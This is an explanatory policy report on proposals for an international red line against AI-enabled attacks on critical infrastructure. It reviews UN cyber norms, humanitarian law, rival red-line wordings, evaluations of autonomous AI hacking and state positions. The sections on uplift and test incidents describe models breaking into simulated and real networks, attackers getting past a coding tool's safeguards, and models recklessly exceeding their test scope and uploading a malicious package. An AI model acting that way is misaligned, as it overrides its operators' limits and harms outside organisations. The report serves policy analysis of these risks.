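# Should AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure be an internationally agreed red line?

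## What international rules already say about attacks on critical infrastructure

States have agreed rules on hacking one another's power grids, hospitals and banks, but none written for artificial intelligence. Some scientists, campaigners and security experts want governments to add a red line against AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. Supporters argue that AI makes such attacks faster and cheaper and lets more people carry them out. Sceptics reply that states accepted a voluntary norm in 2015 against damaging each other's infrastructure, that several of them still keep the means to do so, and that a second promise may be no more effective. Much of the disagreement is about how far the existing rules go.

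A red line is a specific prohibition that states agree never to violate, either as a political commitment or a legally binding one. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as energy, water, health care, finance and communications. There is no international list of these systems; each state draws up its own, and some are broad. The US list has a "commercial facilities" sector that includes casinos, campgrounds and film studios. According to a commentary at Just Security, the United States therefore counts North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures as an attack on critical infrastructure, which many other countries would not expect.

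An AI-enabled attack is a cyber operation that damages or disrupts systems and in which AI does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a human directs each step. According to *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, some AI tools can now handle complex tasks at every stage of such an operation, from scouting a network and finding its weaknesses to breaking in and causing damage.

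An attack damages or disrupts a system, while espionage copies information and leaves the system running. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime in order to be able to disrupt it later. An engineer who finds an intruder in a water company's control system may be unable to tell which of the three is under way, because the break-in can look the same until the intruder acts. The rules treat them very differently, though. UN negotiators have routinely left espionage out of their talks because no major power wants to discuss it, according to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

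### The UN norms of 2015

The main peacetime text is a set of eleven voluntary, non-binding norms. Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, agreed on them in June 2015 and published them in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Diplomats write of "ICTs", information and communications technologies, where most people would say "cyber". Four of the norms bear on attacks against infrastructure:

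- Norm 13(f): a state should neither carry out nor knowingly back a cyber operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or hinders it in serving the public, if the operation is "contrary to its obligations under international law".
- Norm 13(g): states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure.
- Norm 13(h): states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from their own territory.
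- Norm 13(c): states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs.

The United States pushed for the infrastructure norms in particular, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. All UN member states have since endorsed the full set of norms, and they reaffirmed it in July 2025.

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by a second group, from 25 states, explains what the norms mean in practice. Under norm 13(c), a government that learns of a wrongful operation running from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it. It need not monitor everything on its networks, and it is not responsible for an attack merely because the attack came through its servers. Under norm 13(h), a state that is asked for help should offer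 what it reasonably can, with no guarantee of a result. The norms address only governments, so they help against criminals who attack hospitals for ransom only if the state where those criminals work is willing and able to act.

Norm 13(f) is the closest thing to an existing red line, but its phrase about international law weakens it. The 2015 report that contains the norm also states that norms do not seek to prohibit action that is otherwise lawful, so norm 13(f) rules out only attacks on infrastructure that were already illegal. A state that considers its operation lawful, for instance as self-defence or as a strike on a military target in wartime, can switch off a power station and still claim to respect the norm. The experts' summary at the front of the report omits this phrase about international law, which makes the rule seem much stronger than it is.

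States have not settled which attacks international law forbids. They agree that the UN Charter applies, including its ban on the threat or use of force and its principle of non-intervention. They also agreed, in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), that an operation too mild to count as force may still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention, "depending on the circumstances", but they have not agreed on which circumstances. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, found that after five years of talks governments still differed on how sovereignty, non-intervention and the law of war apply in practice.

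The wording has other gaps. It covers activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its use, so it probably excludes pre-positioning, which does neither until someone exploits it. RUSI suggested a separate norm against planting malware in other nations' infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption, which would hardly be necessary if the 2015 text already covered this. The word "intentionally" could also cause problems with AI. Suppose a government sends an AI agent against a military network, and the agent finds a connection nobody had planned for and disables a hospital. The government could argue that it never intended the damage.

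These rules apply whether a government uses AI or human hackers to open the circuit breakers of a foreign grid, because the norms concern what a state does and to what target. In their 2025 United Nations report, states called technologies neutral in themselves, while noting that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity. The 2015 norms therefore cover a state's use of AI to attack. RUSI's complaint that they do not address AI is right in a narrower sense, because they contain almost nothing on who may build or release a system that can attack, or whether a human must approve the operation. The closest provision is norm 13(i), which says states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools, but a general-purpose model that can write both a software patch and an intrusion is not obviously a malicious tool.

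### The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015

On 23 December 2015, the same day that the General Assembly called on all member states to follow the norms, attackers cut the power at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine without using AI. They had got into the companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments. That afternoon they took over the operators' workstations and opened breakers at dozens of substations, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours. They also wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so engineers had to drive out and restore the power by hand.

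The facts closely fit norm 13(f), because the attackers deliberately impaired a public service. But a breach also requires that a state was behind the operation and that the operation violated international law. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, and American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. Russia denies involvement. There is a good case that turning off a neighbour's civilian electricity at least violates its sovereignty. However, Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict, so the law of armed conflict is also relevant, and how it treats blackouts is disputed.

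The experts had not named a body to decide such questions or set any consequence for a breach. If the accusation is correct, a state whose own expert joined the consensus in June had disregarded it by December. One violation is weak evidence that a norm is useless, since states violate treaties too. The norm did give governments agreed language for condemning the attack, but it did not keep customers from losing power.

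### The Global Mechanism

Any new rule from the UN's cyber talks would now be negotiated in the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on ICT security. It replaced two decades of temporary groups and is open to every member state. It held its first substantive plenary in New York on 20–24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN.

The forum decides by consensus, which in effect gives each state a veto, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out. The old split between governments that want to implement the existing norms and governments that want binding ones has carried over into the new body. Still, consensus did produce the 2015 norms, and a rule that the main cyber powers had voted against would not restrain the states best able to carry out cyberattacks. But consensus also makes progress slow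 and texts cautious, and even the appointment of working-group leaders caused an argument in July.

Two thematic groups will do much of the detailed work and are due to hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026. One of them, led by Australia and Egypt, deals with emerging threats and with how technological developments affect critical infrastructure, so it is the natural place to raise an AI red line. It can send draft recommendations to the plenary but cannot adopt anything itself.

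Delegates raised AI repeatedly in July. They described it as a force multiplier that automates the search for software flaws and helps attackers with few resources, according to a summary of the session by the disarmament research institute UNIDIR, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). Pakistan asked for clear commitments that health care, energy and water stay off-limits in peace and in conflict, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). But the UNIDIR summary also lists a request not to duplicate other UN discussions, including those on AI governance.

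That seems sensible, but it could mean that neither forum discusses AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. The main UN venue for discussing AI is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the dialogue was about civilian AI. A military or intelligence service's use of AI against a foreign power grid does not obviously fit there, and diplomats in the cyber forum may say that AI should be left to the dialogue. López chairs the Global Mechanism and co-chairs the dialogue, so she is well placed to prevent this. No one has yet shown how the two processes would share the work.

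### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is binding in wartime and applies to cyber operations connected with a conflict just as it does to missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for that law, has explained how it interprets these obligations. Under the principle of distinction, the parties may attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, they must not attack even a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The ICRC includes indirect harm that an attacker could reasonably foresee, such as the effect of a power cut on people who depend on the supply. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

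Hospitals have further protection. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical units, staff and transport, and the ICRC's lawyers extend this to the computer systems and data that medical care depends on. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which states take part alongside the national societies, adopted without a vote a resolution on ICT activities in armed conflict. Gisel and Rodenhäuser, two ICRC lawyers, describe it as the first humanitarian resolution of its kind. The participants called on warring parties to protect medical services, "including with regard to ICT activities", and to protect civilian infrastructure that serves several countries, such as undersea cables. Like the UN norms, the resolution is not a treaty, and the participants acknowledged that states hold different views on how the law applies to these activities.

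The rules are harder to apply to infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share. A power station may supply both an air base and a hospital, and a data centre may hold army files alongside a city's medical records. Military use can turn such a facility, or part of it, into a military objective. It then loses its immunity from attack, and only the rules on proportionality and precautions still protect civilians. The ICRC wants governments to keep military and civilian systems apart where feasible, but this would be expensive for many grids and cloud services. Before attacking a shared system, an attacker has to estimate the effects on civilians, often with poor information about what is connected to it.

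Lawyers also disagree about operations that disable a system without breaking it. The strictest rules of humanitarian law govern "attacks", and support is growing for the view that a cyber operation expected to kill, injure or physically damage counts as one. It is less clear whether the term covers an operation that freezes a bank's computers for a week but leaves every machine intact. If it does not, the specific ban on attacking civilian objects does not apply. *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (Zhou, 2026) warns that overly narrow readings of the word could be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. Most cyber operations in current wars cause no damage comparable to that of a missile, so most fall into this disputed category. The operation behind the Ukrainian blackout mostly did too, except where it overwrote devices' software.

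A state might reasonably fear that an absolute ban on cyberattacks against infrastructure would leave commanders with explosives as the lawful alternative. A cyber operation that turns off a radar station's electricity for an hour may spare people whom a bomb would have killed, and the ICRC acknowledges that such operations can let armies achieve their aims without physical destruction. This argument applies to short, well-aimed operations, but it applies much less to those the ICRC has recorded in recent wars, including power cuts affecting hundreds of thousands of people and disruption to water supply, banking and transport.

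The ICRC has been careful on AI. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the ICRC's legal adviser urged states at the July plenary to deepen their shared understanding of the law, with attention to critical digital infrastructure and civilian data. The working paper published the same month goes further. It expresses concern that greater speed and autonomy will raise the risk of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation, and that poorly safeguarded tools will spread to people who do not know the law or do not care about it. The paper maintains that existing law covers operations involving AI. It does not propose a ban, but it asks states to consider whether existing law offers enough protection or "whether additional limits are needed".

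### Calls for stronger rules

Guterres has gone further than the ICRC on infrastructure. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023, he urged states to declare the infrastructure essential to public services off-limits to malicious cyber activity, and to set up an independent mechanism to hold states to account. Neither proposal was specific to AI, and the declaration would close the largest gap in norm 13(f) only if states left out the reference to existing legal obligations. His recent statements on AI are broader. In the July 2026 speech in Geneva, he discussed red lines for human rights and for decisions in courts, health care and policing, and repeated his demand for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but he did not mention cyberattacks on infrastructure. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by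 independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts that Guterres convened in 2023, was more cautious about hard limits. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations, chiefly for new institutions, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and an office within the UN. The scientific panel and the dialogue now exist. None of the recommendations was a ban on a particular use of AI, so the report offers little direct support for a red line on infrastructure. The panel said that a stronger international body, with powers to verify and enforce, might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

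The best-known proposal from industry came in February 2017, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would promise not to target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure. He also wanted governments to report software flaws to the companies affected instead of stockpiling them, and to limit the spread of cyber weapons. Governments never opened negotiations on such a treaty. In 2018 Microsoft and more than thirty other firms made their own promises in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which has since grown to nearly 160 companies.

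The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) sets out the signatories' current position. They restate a "no offense" principle, criticise the Global Mechanism's consensus rule for encouraging weak agreements, and warn that many governments are rewriting their cyber strategies to favour offence. They call AI's new hacking abilities a watershed that requires a major increase in international cooperation. However, they ask states only for restraint, common thresholds and respect for existing norms, which is much less than the convention Smith had in mind.

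Critics object, with some justification, that the companies ask states for limits while selling to their armed forces. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle to compete for cloud-computing work worth up to $9 billion. Such firms would also benefit from a rule that protects their property, because a data centre that serves an army may become a lawful target, as the ICRC warns. Their self-interest does not make the proposed rule a bad one, and storing an army's files is very different from attacking a power grid. But the signatories promise to oppose cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", which leaves them free to supply a military that conducts cyber operations against targets it considers legitimate.

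## Deciding what an AI red line would prohibit

The proposals for an AI red line differ in what they would forbid and whom they would bind. A rule could take four forms:

- A capability limit: no AI system may be able to carry out a given kind of attack.
- A release limit: nobody may make systems with a given attack capability available without effective controls.
- A use ban: nobody may use AI to attack listed targets, whoever holds the capability.
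- A human-authorisation rule: only a human may decide to start a given kind of AI-enabled attack.

Limits on AI capabilities and on the release of AI systems mainly bind the companies and laboratories that build them. Bans on use and rules requiring human authorisation bind whoever carries out attacks, which in an agreement between states mainly means armed forces and intelligence services.

### The proposed wordings

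The earliest of the main proposals is a capability limit. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed ruling out any AI system that could carry out cyberattacks on its own and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This wording does not mention critical infrastructure. A system that could empty a cryptocurrency exchange would cross the line, while one that could shut down a hospital's computers would cross it only if that counted as equivalent harm. The statement does not define "serious". Developers would have to show, through testing or even mathematical proof, that their systems stay within the line.

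The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, comes closer to addressing infrastructure. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away, and no agreement is in sight. The campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, but one of its examples is a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure".

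The 2026 version of the campaign's page lists three things this ban should cover at a minimum. The first is AI help that lets novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their login details. The second is an attack on hardened critical infrastructure that an AI system carries out alone from start to finish. The third is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws consistently faster than defenders can patch them.

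Only the case about hardened targets mentions infrastructure, and it would exclude an agent that could defeat only badly protected water companies, even though such an agent could do a lot of damage. Under the case about patching, a model could cross the line without changing, because whether attackers outpace defenders depends partly on how quickly organisations install updates.

By the time IDAIS met in London on 17–19 April 2026, the scientists were more worried about who would get these capabilities. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They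 wanted these measures set out in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This would limit release, possibly only temporarily, since the delay is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws.

The London statement does not cover states' own attacks, and its English and Chinese versions define "non-state actors" differently. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The official Chinese translation, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), defines them as actors without government authorisation. A criminal gang that hacks on a government's orders would fit only the English definition. Negotiators would have to settle this difference, because governments do use such groups.

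In a commentary on a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives a different forecast from the scientists'. It expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain concentrated among highly capable states, while criminals and activists use commercial or open-source tools to improve what they already do. The two views are partly compatible, because a criminal with tools that matched those of states a year earlier may still be able to shut down a hospital.

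In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed limits on governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that humans should keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This human-authorisation rule would allow an attack on a power grid as long as a person had decided to launch it, and it would protect only the United States and China from each other.

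Jiang proposed red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. These protections are in effect a use ban if they cover every AI-enabled attack on those sectors, but are close to Sisson's rule with a more specific list if they cover only attacks that no human approved. Tsinghua CISS, the research centre that convenes the dialogue with Brookings, has suggested that the two countries identify protected categories of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

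### How much AI helps attackers

The case for a special rule depends largely on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. The most striking recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, lacked the weak route that AISI's earlier simulations contained for models to find, and its designers followed many standard defensive practices.

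GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

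Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

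AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. The result measures uplift only indirectly, because AISI tested models working alone and did not compare human attackers with and without them. But $168 is so much cheaper than days of work by a skilled team that some uplift is hard to doubt, at least for attackers who can get a model without its safeguards.

Results are more mixed when models are tested on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing firm Irregular, describes trials in which models had to attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. This suggests that expert human attackers still have an advantage on the most difficult targets, though they may not keep it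 for long.

AI has already played a large part in real intrusions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese hackers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies with minimal human involvement. Anthropic described the campaign as espionage, so it was not an attack that damaged or disrupted systems. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the hackers were using its service, and CNAS warns that most AI-enabled attacks will be less visible. The US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities. Counts of known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

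According to Paris Peace Forum (2026), criminals and state-linked groups are trying to use both proprietary and freely downloadable models to carry out attacks from start to finish. There is less evidence that they succeed. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton calls the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the first time a model completed a whole attack in the real world. Booz Allen was promoting its own product at the time, so its claim deserves some caution.

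### Accidental break-ins during tests

Some models have entered real systems when nobody wanted them to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

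Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's model also went beyond its assigned scope in independent tests.

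Human error contributed to at least the Anthropic cases, and better isolation of test systems would probably prevent many similar incidents. Even so, the incidents show that models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones. They also matter for the choice of rule, because nobody at these companies had decided to attack the organisations whose systems the models entered.

### From a company network to a power plant

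Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not an energy company as its name suggests. To stop a power plant, an attacker usually has to get from the office network into the separate systems that run the machinery, understand what each control does, and get past safety equipment and staff who can intervene by hand, as engineers did in Ukraine in 2015. A simulated computer network leaves out most of these steps.

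AISI also has a simulation of industrial control systems, called Cooling Tower, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about how well it could handle the industrial equipment. A later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That is progress towards disrupting a plant, but AISI has acknowledged that its simulations at that stage lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

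Sulmeyer argues in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had wide and lasting strategic effects because attackers could not confidently predict what their operations would do, had to work within complex secrecy rules, and lacked enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. AI clearly helps with the shortage of experts. It is less obvious that a model can predict how a particular grid will behave when an attacker opens its breakers, because that depends on equipment and local knowledge that may not be on any computer. The evidence that AI helps attackers is therefore much stronger for break-ins, data theft and ransom attacks than for prolonged blackouts. Hospitals are a more worrying case because attackers can disrupt care by freezing computers, without damaging any machinery.

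### Whether a capability limit has already failed

On a plain reading, AI systems have probably already crossed the Beijing line. A model that independently takes over a research company's network could cause serious financial losses by stealing or destroying what it finds. OpenAI has rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target.

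AISI's network had no active defenders and the models had a head start, so a developer could reasonably doubt that the models would always succeed against a well-run company. But the Beijing wording does not require them to always succeed, and many companies are easier targets than Zero Energy.

Whether safeguards should count is harder to decide. If the "AI system" is the product that customers use, with its refusals and monitoring, it may still stay within the red line for most users. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But about one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying until monitoring detects the attempts. If the "AI system" is the underlying model, safeguards are irrelevant, because anyone who has the model can remove them.

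The Beijing signatories wanted developers and governments to work out how to test for their red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. It is too late for that with cyberattacks. A capability limit would now require developers to withdraw or retrain existing systems, which is a much greater demand than not building them. Negotiators could draw a narrower line around attacks that physically damage infrastructure, but the Cooling Tower results suggest that models might cross it before negotiations ended.

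In practice, companies have adopted something closer to a release limit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's policy of halting development of a model at the critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI then released its Critical-rated models with tighter safeguards and gave a more permissive version only to approved security users. OpenAI chose those safeguards itself, and the London signatories wanted to replace this arrangement with a legal compact.

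### Four cases

The four kinds of rule lead to very different results in practice. The table assumes that each model can carry out a complete attack alone, that the hospital and the grid are on the list of protected targets, and that the security team has the hospital's permission. Other laws may still forbid what one of these rules permits.

| Case | Capability limit | Release limit | Use ban | Human-authorisation rule |
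|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security team uses AI to test a hospital's defences | Forbids the model, so the team cannot run the test | Permits the test if the team has controlled access | Permits the test, because the hospital agreed to it | Permits the test |
| A model under test breaks into a real company by accident | Forbids the model | Unclear, because the developer had not released it | Unclear, because nobody chose the target | Forbids the break-in, but only if the company is a protected target |
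| A criminal uses a downloaded model against a hospital | Forbids the model | Forbids the developer from publishing the model without effective controls | Forbids the attack | Permits the attack, because a human started it |
| A state uses AI in a human-approved strike on a grid | Forbids the model | Permits the strike if the state kept the model to itself | Forbids the strike | Permits the strike |

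A capability limit is the only rule that clearly forbids something in every row, but it would also restrict the security test. Defenders need to find the same flaws that attackers look for, and AI already helps them do this. In a two-week exercise, engineers at AISI used advanced models to search a test version of their own research platform and found several real problems. One was a previously unknown error in their cloud set-up that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes similar trials run by the UK government. A ban on these models would leave defenders worse off, because they would lose the models while attackers who ignored the ban kept using them.

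This objection is strong against a capability limit but much weaker against a release limit. The London scientists wanted developers to give verified defenders early access so that they could fix flaws before wider release. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. A large bank can easily prove that it is a genuine defender, but a small hospital in a poor country may have no security team to apply. Early access also helps only organisations that act on what the model finds, and old industrial equipment can be hard to update.

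Another objection is that states should ban the harm regardless of the tool that causes it. Patients suffer just as much if a human hacker shuts down their hospital, and the UN cyber norms already apply whatever technology a state uses. A use ban that covered only AI would also lead to disputes about how much of the work AI had done. The objection is strongest in the case of the state attacking a grid. A use ban could be stricter there than the existing norm, for example by having no exception for operations that a state considers lawful, but states could write the same wording into a rule for all cyberattacks.

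Supporters of an AI rule reply that AI changes the speed and scale of attacks and can take decisions out of human hands. Speed matters most in exchanges between governments. Jiang warned that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, for instance if one country's defensive AI responded to suspicious activity and the other country took the response for an attack. A ban on causing harm would not necessarily prevent this, because each side might believe it was only defending itself. Requiring a human decision would slow the exchange, but it would also slow defence.

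Scale is a better argument for controlling release. The London signatories pointed out that attackers can now go after many targets with the kind of operation they once aimed at one. Attacking hospitals is already illegal in most countries, and another ban would probably deter few criminals. A release limit applies earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish the model, and a developer is much easier to regulate than an anonymous gang. That advantage largely disappears once a capable model is free to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

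The test incidents support the argument about loss of control, since a ban on deliberate attacks does little when nobody meant to attack. A release limit does not clearly cover the incidents either, because the developers had not released the models. States could address this by requiring developers to isolate dangerous models during tests and by treating a model's connection to the internet as a form of release. Neither the Beijing line nor the campaign's example of a release limit explicitly includes these measures.

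Autonomous systems complicate a human-authorisation rule. Sisson's version covers the decision to initiate an attack, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15 hours on Zero Energy after receiving its goal. An officer could approve an operation in the morning and not know by evening which systems the model had entered. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" requires, so that they do not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. For attacks on infrastructure, the definition would have to specify whether one approval at the start is enough, or whether a person must also approve each new target and the final step that causes the damage.

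## Why governments with offensive cyber forces resist binding limits

A binding limit would need the consent of governments that carry out cyber operations themselves, and those governments have practical reasons to resist one. A cyber operation can damage an opponent without starting a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 and that Iran blames on the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The alternative might have been an air strike. Cyber operations can also support an army. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an attack disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used and, as a side effect, cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. Hidden access to a rival's power grid may also serve as a deterrent. The New York Times reported in 2019 that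 the United States had placed malware in Russia's grid, partly as a warning.

Access to a network usually stays useful only while it is secret, because an owner who discovers it can fix the flaw and remove the intruder. A missile, by contrast, can be displayed and still used later. This makes restraint in cyber operations very hard to demonstrate. A government that wanted to show how little access it had would need to reveal which networks it was in and how it got there, and its rival would still not know whether the list was complete. AI may make disclosure less damaging by helping a state find new ways in to replace those it reveals. But a promise to give up access would then be less reassuring, since the state could quickly regain it.

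Governments also fear that only they would comply. A state that kept its promise would lose the ability to retaliate in kind, while a rival could work through criminals or activists and deny involvement. In July 2026, France, Israel and the Netherlands complained about states hiding behind such groups, according to the United Nations transcript of the Global Mechanism's debate on threats.

How hard this problem is to solve depends on what each government wants most. If both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, the main obstacle is mistrust, and better information could help. If each prefers to keep its own access while the other gives it up, better information won't be enough, because learning that a rival has disarmed makes cheating more attractive.

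There is a good argument that the big powers should prefer mutual restraint. The United States, China and Europe all have a lot to lose from cyberattacks because their hospitals, banks and power stations depend heavily on networks. A Chinese official made this case in a 2024 speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, arguing that major powers must accept their own vulnerability and follow the same rules. In September 2015 The New York Times reported that Washington and Beijing were negotiating a promise not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. At the summit that followed, they committed not to steal commercial secrets and welcomed the new UN norms, but made no such bilateral promise.

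The argument for binding limits is weaker for a country such as North Korea, which has much less connected infrastructure to protect. Even a highly connected power may believe that its ability to retaliate protects it better than other countries' promises not to attack.

Countries without offensive cyber forces can also be reluctant to negotiate a treaty. Kiribati, a Pacific island state that cannot retaliate, called international law its only defence, according to the United Nations transcript of the legal debate, but asked for patience on new binding obligations. Its delegation had three people, and three years of talks on the UN cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all its capacity without making its networks any safer.

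### United States

The United States supports the voluntary norms and rejects a treaty. Its delegate told the July session that the Global Mechanism was "not a vehicle for new legally binding agreements" and that such agreements were impossible while some members were attacking others. The delegate also restated the norm on critical infrastructure and denied that the existing norms had gaps.

Continuing attacks do not by themselves rule out a treaty, since states often write binding rules because the conduct they want to stop is common. Ukraine made a better argument against binding rules in the debate on norms, recorded in another United Nations transcript. Russia already violates the UN Charter, which is binding, so Ukraine saw little reason to think that Russia would obey binding cyber rules. Cuba, by contrast, argued that the rise in attacks showed that voluntary norms were clearly not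 enough.

The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 treats offensive operations as a normal way to change adversaries' behaviour. At the July session, Iran accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during the February 2026 war, with targets that included banks, fuel distribution and industrial control systems. The US delegate neither admitted nor denied the attacks, but expressed pleasure that Iran had noticed that "the cyber domain is changing". The delegate also warned that countries using cyber operations to hurt others would "pay a heavy price". Israel said that its actions had complied with the law of armed conflict.

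A presidential memorandum issued in August will let vetted US firms carry out specified cyber-surveillance of foreign criminal organisations, with written government approval for every operation, according to *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026). The memorandum covers surveillance, not attacks, but it suggests that the US government can accept a requirement for official approval when it sets the requirement itself.

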